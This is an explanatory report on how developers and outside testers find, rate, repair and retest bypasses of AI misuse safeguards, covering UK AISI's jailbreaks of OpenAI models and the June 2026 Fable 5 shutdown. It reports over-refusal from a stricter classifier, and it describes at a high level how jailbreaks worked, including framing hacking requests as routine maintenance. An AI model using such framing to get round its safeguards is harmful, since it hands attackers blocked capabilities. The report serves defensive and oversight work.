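The full report, like the test logs, should go only to a few named people, by a secure route. Everyone else, including most managers, can work from a summary that gives the layer that failed, the attack's success rate and the hours of testing.

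### Reproducing and rating the finding

The developer should try the bypass on the version the testers attacked and then on the current one. If it works only on the old version, somebody may already have repaired the weakness, or the two versions may differ in some setting that nobody recorded. If it works on neither, the report probably lacks a detail, which the testers can usually supply.

The logs then show how far the attack got. In the invented case, suppose the model complied and the topical classifier correctly passed the conversation to the safety monitor, which classified it as harmless. Training the model to refuse such requests would help, but the monitor would still make the same mistake the next time the model complied.

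Rating a bypass takes longer than rating most software bugs because evaluators have to find out how much useful help it unlocks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak unlocked, then how much it damaged the model's abilities. In cybersecurity, it tried each jailbreak on a small part of ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, before running the whole benchmark. This reduced the time spent on weak findings.

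A developer may also decide that a weakness in one layer is tolerable because another layer covers it. Before the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, persistent expert testers could get the model itself to fail on biological requests. OpenAI said that its monitor had identified the high-priority jailbreaks, and that the final launch configuration blocked the severe ones it had verified. Relying on the monitor is reasonable as long as it works, but anyone who later gets past it will face a model whose refusals are already weak. The developer should keep reports of such weaknesses open and rate them again whenever the monitor changes.

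Developers usually rate the severity of weaknesses in their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set the timetable for repairs alone, and don't guarantee that they will act. They point out that a developer has reason to understate a successful attack, since it likes to advertise that its models withstand testing. Testers have reason to overstate it, because a severe finding is better for their reputation.

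Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading rules, let an independent expert hear appeals, and report how often management overrules that expert. In an arranged test, the two sides can more simply agree on the rules before anyone has found anything.

A common severity scale would also help, because one company may treat a weakness as an emergency while another considers it minor. Anthropic has published a severity framework for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company is working with industry partners on a common rating system, but doesn't say whether it is the same one.

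### A patch or a lasting repair

Developers can fix some software bugs permanently. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the website runs them. Developers can prevent this by strictly separating commands from data. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) reports the NCSC's warning that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely, because language models don't reliably separate the two.

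Misuse safeguards have a similar problem. Harmful requests have no fixed form, and a classifier estimates from its training examples whether a text is harmful. A repair changes the estimate for texts that resemble the reported one, so a variant that looks different enough may still get through.

For the invented bypass, the quickest repair is to block conversations that closely resemble the reported one. This might take an hour or two and would inconvenience almost no legitimate users, but the tester could probably find a variant the same afternoon. Training the monitor on hundreds of generated variants takes longer, but should also stop some attacks that nobody has reported yet. If the monitor doesn't receive a part of the conversation that it needs to detect the attack, the developer will have to redesign the system, as Anthropic did in 2025. The developer could also make the monitor stricter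 about the whole subject, which would stop many attacks but also block a lot of legitimate work.

OpenAI has partly chosen to be strict. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and it lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured how often the model would build a proof-of-concept exploit, which security staff use to check whether attackers could really use a flaw. The model did so for 2.4% of the requests normally and for 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. A developer this strict would probably lose many legitimate customers without such a programme.

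There is some disagreement about how quickly a developer can fix a whole class of bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong approach to jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class after seeing a few examples. Both could be right about different faults, since examples can correct a safeguard's misjudgement but not a gap in its design.

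Fixing bypasses one at a time won't work when there are too many of them. FAR.AI combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested. Variants are also getting easier to produce. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

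A developer can block a reported bypass immediately and work on the wider class of bypasses afterwards, but staff may close the report after the quick block without fixing the cause. The NCSC's toolkit has a single "remediated" state for fixed reports, which is enough for most software. For safeguards, it would help to add a state for bypasses that the developer has blocked without fixing the cause.

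### Testing the repair

Software developers use regression tests, which they rerun after every change to check that earlier faults haven't come back. Safeguards need these too, starting with one that retries the reported bypass.

A single failed attempt is weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose the invented bypass used to work one time in five, and the developer tries it 20 times after the repair without success. This would happen only about 1% of the time if the repair had done nothing, but about 12% of the time if it had halved the success rate, so a careful developer would run at least 50 attempts.

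The developer should also test variants that it didn't use in the repair. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests come from an automated attacker whose output OpenAI kept out of the training data. If the model resisted only the attacks it had trained on, it would score much worse on that half.

Regression tests should also include older bypasses and harmless requests, because a fix for one gap can open another or cause needless refusals. Replacing the model can also undo repairs, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant to attacks than its predecessor.

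After the developer tries to fix a bypass, the testers who found it should attack again. They know why it worked and can often tell quickly whether the fix addresses the cause. They can start by trying the old attack on requests that the developer hasn't seen. SecureBio's second look at GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly this kind of retest.

It is at least as useful to measure how long the same team takes to find a new bypass. If the original took six hours and the next one takes 40 hours, the repair has made the system much stronger, even though the testers still got through. If the next one takes an hour, the repair probably blocked only the original bypass. Testers get faster as they learn a system, so a slightly shorter time may not mean that the safeguards got worse.

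### UK AISI's rounds with OpenAI in 2026

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before the model's release on 23 April. It found a universal jailbreak that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model worked as an agent over several turns. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but it doesn't say what the updates were. It sent UK AISI a version to check, but a configuration problem in that version prevented the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says its launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns, but it reports those campaigns separately from UK AISI's test. The launch configuration may well have blocked UK AISI's jailbreak too, though no outside tester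 has confirmed this.

The missing retest was probably avoidable. Testers can quickly check a version as soon as they receive it by sending a few plain requests that each layer should block, and ask for a new copy if something looks wrong. The agreement could also reserve a few days for the retest, so a faulty copy doesn't use up all the time left before launch.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which changed the system in response. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often developing them within hours. Some let the model complete long agent tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. According to OpenAI, they also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks.

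The repairs between rounds didn't stop UK AISI from finding new jailbreaks, but they may have made the search harder. OpenAI doesn't give the number of rounds or how long each took, and "within hours" would be true whether the time rose or fell. The institute also had grey-box access and presumably knew the system better with each round.

OpenAI says that by the launch on 9 July it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that UK AISI reported. It says it fully mitigated the findings of the four private firms that tested the same model, which is a stronger claim. UK AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar jailbreaks, which suggests it thought the repairs left the underlying weakness in place.

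OpenAI says that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models it added in September, have the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so UK AISI's warning probably applies to them too, unless OpenAI has strengthened those safeguards since July.

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, relies more on the company's own tests. OpenAI reran old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on established attacks, and searched automatically for new ones. It found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks, and neither the cyber jailbreaks among them nor the variations produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. The model was capable of the tasks, since OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on that benchmark with the access given to vetted defenders.

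The search for new techniques found jailbreaks that gave help with developing exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing these when it published the card. One measured part of the search used about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours. This figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its attackers have become more efficient, so the lower total does not show that OpenAI tried less hard than it did for GPT-5.6, which had 700,000 hours.

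The regression result is good news, but the test would miss a jailbreak that extracted prohibited advice without producing a complete exploit. Some of the old jailbreaks might also have failed on any new model, regardless of its safeguards, because testers had developed them against older models.

OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably favours Astra, because OpenAI's attacker models wrote prompts for at least some of these tests specifically to beat earlier models. It also covers only the model's own refusals. If attacks were independent, someone who tried five would get past Astra's refusals about 36% of the time and past Sol's about 93% of the time. Attacks aren't independent, so OpenAI also runs a separate test in which attackers adapt over a conversation, and the model passes at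 a given number of attempts only if it resists all of them.

OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing covers SecureBio and four private organisations but doesn't mention UK AISI. In September, AISI published a study of whether Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, but its list of red-team posts, which runs to late November, includes no result for Astra's misuse safeguards. AISI may have unpublished work on them, since Britain's AI minister said in October that the institute was testing the safeguards of the newest models.

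| | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.6, July | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | UK AISI | UK AISI | OpenAI, and four private firms |
| Effort | Six hours of expert work | Several rounds, hours not stated | About 200,000 GPU-hours for part of OpenAI's search; firms' hours not stated |
| Finding | A universal cyber jailbreak | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | New jailbreaks from OpenAI's search; none from the firms that met its severity criteria |
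| Fix | Several updates, not described | Work on the specific jailbreaks reported | Mitigations, not described |
| Retest | UK AISI could not verify the final configuration | New jailbreaks in each later round; no confirmed retest of the launch version | By OpenAI, still under way; no outside retest stated |

### The decision to release

Outside testers supply evidence, and the developer decides whether to launch. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's internal advisory group concluded that the cyber safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, the standard in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight the group gave to the missing retest.

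OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely although UK AISI expected more jailbreaks. It argued that the models couldn't autonomously attack hardened targets from start to finish, that severe harm requires several successful steps, and that defenders would benefit from access while the models were still better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It also promised continuous automated red-teaming and a rapid-response team. The claim about several steps is the weakest, because UK AISI's jailbreaks worked across long tasks, not just single answers. But the model didn't successfully attack a well-defended target on its own in any test the card describes, so the harm from a bypass was probably limited.

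That reasoning wouldn't work for Astra, which can find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks, and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. Starting cautiously makes sense because it is easier to loosen a safeguard later than to undo help the model has already given an attacker.

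A rapid-response team can compensate for some of the bypasses that testing misses. Suppose outsiders find a new universal jailbreak every 30 days, and the developer needs three days to learn about it and repair it. The product is then open to misuse about a tenth of the time. Cutting the three days to a day and a half would halve that, the same benefit as doubling the time it takes outsiders to find each jailbreak. But this works only if the developer hears about the jailbreak, and a criminal who found one would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

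### Reports that arrive without an agreement

A developer is more likely to hear about a jailbreak if outsiders can report it easily. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% provided no channel for reports. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both require researchers to join a bounty programme before reporting jailbreaks related to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also has an open channel for cyber jailbreaks, which it set up after problems with Claude Fable 5 in June.

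Google, Meta and xAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which let a user complain about an answer but not explain the method that produced it. xAI accepts reports about its models by email. Barton-Cooper emailed it a report of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and says he received only an automated reply.

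Staffing may explain some of this, but developers also have a legal disincentive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a known risk could help people who sue the developer for negligence. A law protecting developers who promptly repair reported weaknesses might reduce that disincentive.

Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are particularly awkward to report, because a finder who has signed one developer's confidentiality agreement may not know whether she can warn the others. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it.

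They would eventually like an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, to take reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each took to repair the fault. It would need very good security, because thieves would want its store of working jailbreaks. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. Developers don't have to respond to these reports.

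## When a bypass surfaces after release: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by the night of 12 June nobody outside the company could use it. In between, Anthropic and senior US officials had received a report of a bypass and disagreed about how serious it was.

### Testing before the release

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, but sold Fable 5 to everyone, with much stricter classifiers. When these blocked a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's launch system card, Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber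 tests. Without the safeguards, the public would have had something close to Mythos 5.

Outside teams attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations among the testers, who spent thousands of hours on the work with Anthropic's staff. None found a universal jailbreak. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that a bug bounty also produced none in over 1,000 hours.

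CyberScoop noted at the launch that Anthropic's announcement didn't say whether anyone had found a partial bypass. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the model card reported that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. This jailbreak presumably fell short of Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak, which has to unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anyone who heard only that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak could easily have thought the safeguards were harder to get past than they were.

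### From the finding to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon found that Fable 5 would identify security flaws in software if the request looked like routine maintenance. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models.

It's less clear whether Anthropic or the government heard about the finding first. In its statements, Anthropic confirms that Amazon made the finding and that the government acted after learning of it, but doesn't say when Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Kahn (2026), also writing for Fortune, thought it unclear when Amazon first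 contacted Anthropic. Anthropic probably heard before the government did, but no more than about two days earlier.

We also don't know why Amazon was testing the model. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had requested the tests, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. If the government did ask, Amazon was acting as a kind of outside tester, and it would have been odd not to report back.

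Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials on the evening of the call and the next morning. On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain.

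The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A US official confirmed that his department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order used export controls, which treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person lives in the United States. Anthropic would need approval before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

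The government had never restricted a leading AI model this way. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because export rules were never designed for a model that people use over the internet. Anthropic complied anyway. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, and a court case would have taken far longer than the negotiations did.

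### How serious was the bypass?

The letter gave no technical reasons, so the government's view is known mostly from officials' remarks. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that Mythos had set a bar that other companies' models didn't reach, and that anything at that level should go through the administration so the government could first strengthen its own defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

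The Center for AI Safety gives a better argument for intervening. Anthropic had decided that the version without safeguards was too dangerous to release. If people could easily get past the safeguards, they would have the dangerous version, and the government would normally intervene if another technology posed a risk that large. This argument depends on how much of the model's ability the bypass unlocked.

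Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique. According to the only outside expert known to have read the report, the researchers used publicly known flaws and some they had planted themselves. Other models can find flaws like these, so the experiment couldn't show whether the technique would get Fable 5 to find the difficult ones that only a Mythos-level model can spot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post doesn't describe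 a test on harder flaws.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, gave another reason to doubt that the technique would go so far. He told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that nobody could give Fable 5 all of Linux and tell it to find every security flaw, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. He said only the Mythos models could turn individual demonstrations into complete automated attacks.

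The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic had shown her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the finding was not a guardrail bypass, because the model had helped to find flaws, repair them and check the repair, which is work defenders have to do.

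In a TechCrunch interview that Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models* reproduces, she instead called the method "a guardrail bypass technique" and added that many other models don't need one, because they do the same work when asked directly. Her two statements are compatible. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much of the same work when the researchers asked differently, which is a bypass in the ordinary sense, but most models freely do the work it had refused.

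Anthropic describes this as a bypass of its "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack has to get further before it reaches anything dangerous, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets past the classifiers but stays within this margin gains little. That seems a fair description of most of what Amazon found. The exploit demonstration fits it less well, because Anthropic later listed exploit development among the uses that Fable 5 should block.

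About 100 security professionals, from companies including Google and Nvidia, agreed with Moussouris and signed an open letter that Stamos organised, asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that the order took a good tool from defenders while attackers could use other models. But by Moussouris's account, her colleagues had not read the report when they signed. They knew from their own work what other models could do, but they couldn't judge whether Amazon had found something unusual. The independent evidence on that question comes from one person whom Anthropic chose. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

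### The stronger classifier and the return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, wrote that weekend that the problem was serious but should be easy to resolve. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can offer. An agreement became possible once the two sides were discussing this specific bypass and how to judge future ones.

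On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that the few answers that get through lack enough detail to help an attacker. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, someone who tried 70 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer through, though the failed attempts would give Anthropic's monitoring many chances to detect them. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not variations on it.

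Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix this behaviour without weakening the model for defenders, and she seems to have been at least partly right. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The newsletter article *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that, within days, users were complaining about more restricted coding help and refusals of basic biology questions. (It discloses that Andrew Ng, a founder of its publisher, sits on Amazon's board.) Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so customers still get an answer, but from a weaker model than the one they chose.

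Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, a government body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It doesn't say how long they spent, what access they had or whether they tried variations on Amazon's technique. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but that claim isn't in Anthropic's post. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His remark supports the claim that officials examined the model, but not any particular result.

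CAISI's reported opinion of the old safeguards is a little embarrassing for the government, because if they were extraordinarily strong on 12 June, it is hard to see why the Commerce Department had to restrict the model that night. CAISI could still have thought they were strong in general but had one hole worth closing. Administration officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what it concluded.

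Besides the classifier, Anthropic agreed to security commitments before Commerce dropped the licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with them during testing, and provide computing power for government research. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing by officials. These commitments make a government retest much more likely after the next significant jailbreak, though Anthropic hasn't promised that anyone will publish the result.

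### Putting a number on a bypass

Amazon and the government thought the finding was urgent, Anthropic thought it was minor, and Moussouris thought the model was working as intended. They had no agreed scale for comparing these opinions. Ordinary software has had one for nearly two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in the first days of July. Amazon is one of its partners in the work. Reviewers score a bypass on four criteria, and the total places it in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

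The right-hand column applies the criteria to Amazon's finding, using what Anthropic and Moussouris have said about it:

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass takes an attacker well beyond existing tools | Zero, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | Uncertain. It worked on several flaws |
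| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or effort | Mixed. The request was simple, but the researchers did several further steps by hand |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain it | High, especially once the press had described it |

Capability gain matters far more than the other criteria because a score of zero on it ends the process. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding would have been informational however easy it was to copy. But suppose a government reviewer suspected that the technique would also work on harder flaws and gave it 1 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 3 for ease and 4 for discoverability. The total would rise from zero to ten because of a one-point disagreement on the first criterion. Two competent and honest reviewers could disagree in this way, and they would know to test the technique on harder flaws to settle it.

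The calculated band is a minimum. Reviewers may raise it if, for instance, the bypass relies on a basic ability of the model and the developer has no quick way to block it. Moussouris thought the behaviour couldn't be fixed because it was an essential part of defensive work, but an official could cite the same fact as a reason to raise the rating.

Ratings also change over time, because reviewers compare a bypass with the tools available when they rate it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for measuring what an attacker gains, but it also means that one developer's weak safeguards lower the ratings of bypasses at other companies, since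 a dangerous ability stops counting once a rival's model makes it available.

CNAS proposed a different scale on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Reviewers would judge how many kinds of request a bypass works on, whether it keeps working throughout long agent tasks, how dangerous the help it unlocks is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The scale has no points or formula, so more depends on the reviewer's judgement. The question about long tasks is a useful addition. Anthropic's draft doesn't separately score whether a bypass lasts through them, and UK AISI's jailbreaks of OpenAI's models worried people partly because they did.

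Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, points to the earlier AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The system covers other faults as well as jailbreaks and had reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author would like jailbreak ratings to move there, because people may not trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. He acknowledges that he is a founding member of the OWASP project. His concern is reasonable, though Anthropic's draft does at least involve Amazon, which has been on the other side of a dispute.

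He also warns against relying on scores alone. For years US agencies had to repair software flaws according to their severity scores, which ignored whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected system. CISA has replaced that rule. The same bypass of an AI model's safeguards is much more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, and neither Anthropic's criteria nor CNAS's cover this difference.

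A scale might have kept Fable 5 online for a few more days. A reviewer using either scale would have had to check whether other models could do the same thing, and Anthropic already had an answer on 12 June. The government could then have chosen a milder measure than an export control. CNAS lists several options short of cutting off the public, including a patch and limiting access to users with verified identities.

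But a score alone doesn't tell anyone how soon to act. Anthropic had said in 2025 that adjusting a classifier often took between one and ten days, while the government gave it 90 minutes. Under its draft framework, Anthropic promises immediate work only on the most severe jailbreaks, so it could have put Amazon's finding in an ordinary queue, which is roughly what annoyed the administration. The open letter called for enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026). A usable scale would probably need a deadline for each band, agreed by both sides beforehand.

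The technical argument wasn't the only one. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models, and officials were unhappy about how many organisations it had given access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Some officials may have wanted the controls anyway, in which case a low score would not have changed their minds.

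### When the government hears too

The ordinary repair cycle depends on the developer hearing about a bypass first. Before that cycle had properly started, Amazon's finding reached people who could shut the product down.

Executives and senior officials exchanged much of the information by telephone. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, but the order covered only Anthropic's. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Jassy also took the finding to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The five other companies were also calling officials, and may have found their own bypasses or passed on news of Amazon's. Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak, but officials could easily have taken calls from six worried companies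 as six separate findings.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that it had to work from a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan mention anyone in the government reproducing the bypass before the letter went out. CAISI had staff who could have done so, but in Anthropic's account it does testing only after the order.

CNAS suggests that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent desk for bypass reports, which would reproduce each bypass, try it on other companies' models, rate it and coordinate the response. Trying it on other models is the most valuable step, because it would have settled much of the argument about Fable 5 before anybody had to decide on an order. Whoever finds a bypass could send the same written report to the desk and the developer at the same time, so neither would have to guess what the other had seen.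 The desk would need to work quickly, because a government that believes it faces an emergency won't wait two weeks for a careful comparison.

Anthropic has newly committed to telling the government about significant jailbreaks, but it announced no promise that the government would share the reports it receives with the company. Anthropic's new open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, and the team it is setting up to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, would help if a report got lost or sat unread. They would have made little difference in June if, as Fortune reports, Amazon had already told Anthropic directly.

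Each side also needs reviewers the other will accept. Anthropic was entitled to ask an outside expert for a second opinion, and Moussouris, who had served on government advisory bodies, was well qualified. But Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have inflamed the dispute. If the two sides agreed on a short list of technical reviewers in advance, it would be harder to dismiss an assessment because of who wrote it.

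People who report a bypass and get no response from the developer now know that the government may listen. Few of them can call the Treasury secretary, though, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that ordinary researchers may not feel safe reporting to the developer at all, because looking for harmful answers breaks its usage policies and legal protections for security research may not clearly apply. A company with a stake in the product might keep quiet next time if it thinks that mentioning a modest flaw could take the product off the market. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and an Amazon engineer said that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

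## What is published, what is withheld and how to read it

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's finding, and about CAISI's tests of the repair, comes from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic chose. In safeguard testing, the people who attacked the system often do not write the public account, and when they do, the developer may have to approve it. It therefore helps to know who wrote a statement and who could have changed it before it was published.

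### Who writes each account, and who can change it

Developers publish most results of outside tests in their system cards, and they decide what to include. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, these cards frequently mention outside testers only in abstract terms, and some analyses have found that the quality of such reporting has declined. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that it reports outside assessors' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge relevance. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published let it approve what testers write, but include no right for testers to approve what OpenAI writes about them.

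Developers can also revise a card after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and revised it on 11 and 25 June. It rewrote the description of one safeguard because it had changed how that safeguard worked. It also corrected the stated level of alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions, from "low" to "very low". Anthropic lists the changes at the front of the card, but an article from 10 June may quote a passage that is no longer in the card.

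An institute's own post is better evidence of what its staff think, though still selective. techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, wrote that the UK institute would publish selected results and restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. A company can presumably object to the institute publishing its trade secrets, but it is less clear whether it can block an embarrassing finding.

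UK AISI can publish quickly. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, according to The New York Times. Its safeguard results are harder to find. Its list of red-team posts has 14 entries between February 2025 and late November 2026, and no title or summary gives the result of a misuse safeguard test on a named product. The closest is the September 2025 statement that referred readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own accounts. Some results appear elsewhere. For the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI links to UK AISI's evaluation of that model on cyber tasks, where a reader interested in safeguards might not look.

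CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing its evaluations, but it does not seem to have stopped completely, because its joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July.

In September 2025 only the companies described the findings announced jointly with a government, though readers may assume that both vouch for findings announced this way. CAISI's praise for the Fable 5 safeguards likewise appears in a company's post. A cautious reader would look for the same opinion in something the government published.

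Academic papers usually give more detail, and other researchers can check the methods. In February 2026 UK AISI published research on an automated attack against strong deployed safeguards. But companies often have a say in papers too, because co-authors normally have to agree on the text. UK AISI, for example, worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on a 2025 study of tampering with training data. Papers also tend to come late. The one that probably describes Anthropic's redesigned classifiers appeared four months after the company first mentioned the redesign.

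Companies can't edit newspaper articles, but reporters depend on their sources for access and often have to repeat claims they cannot check. Quartz (2026) attributed to Anthropic the claim that outside red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but people who repeat the claim may leave out the attribution. Retellings also introduce errors, as in a law firm's summary by Whittaker, which dates the companies' September 2025 posts to 6 October, more than three weeks after they appeared.

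### Why details stay secret, and what readers lose

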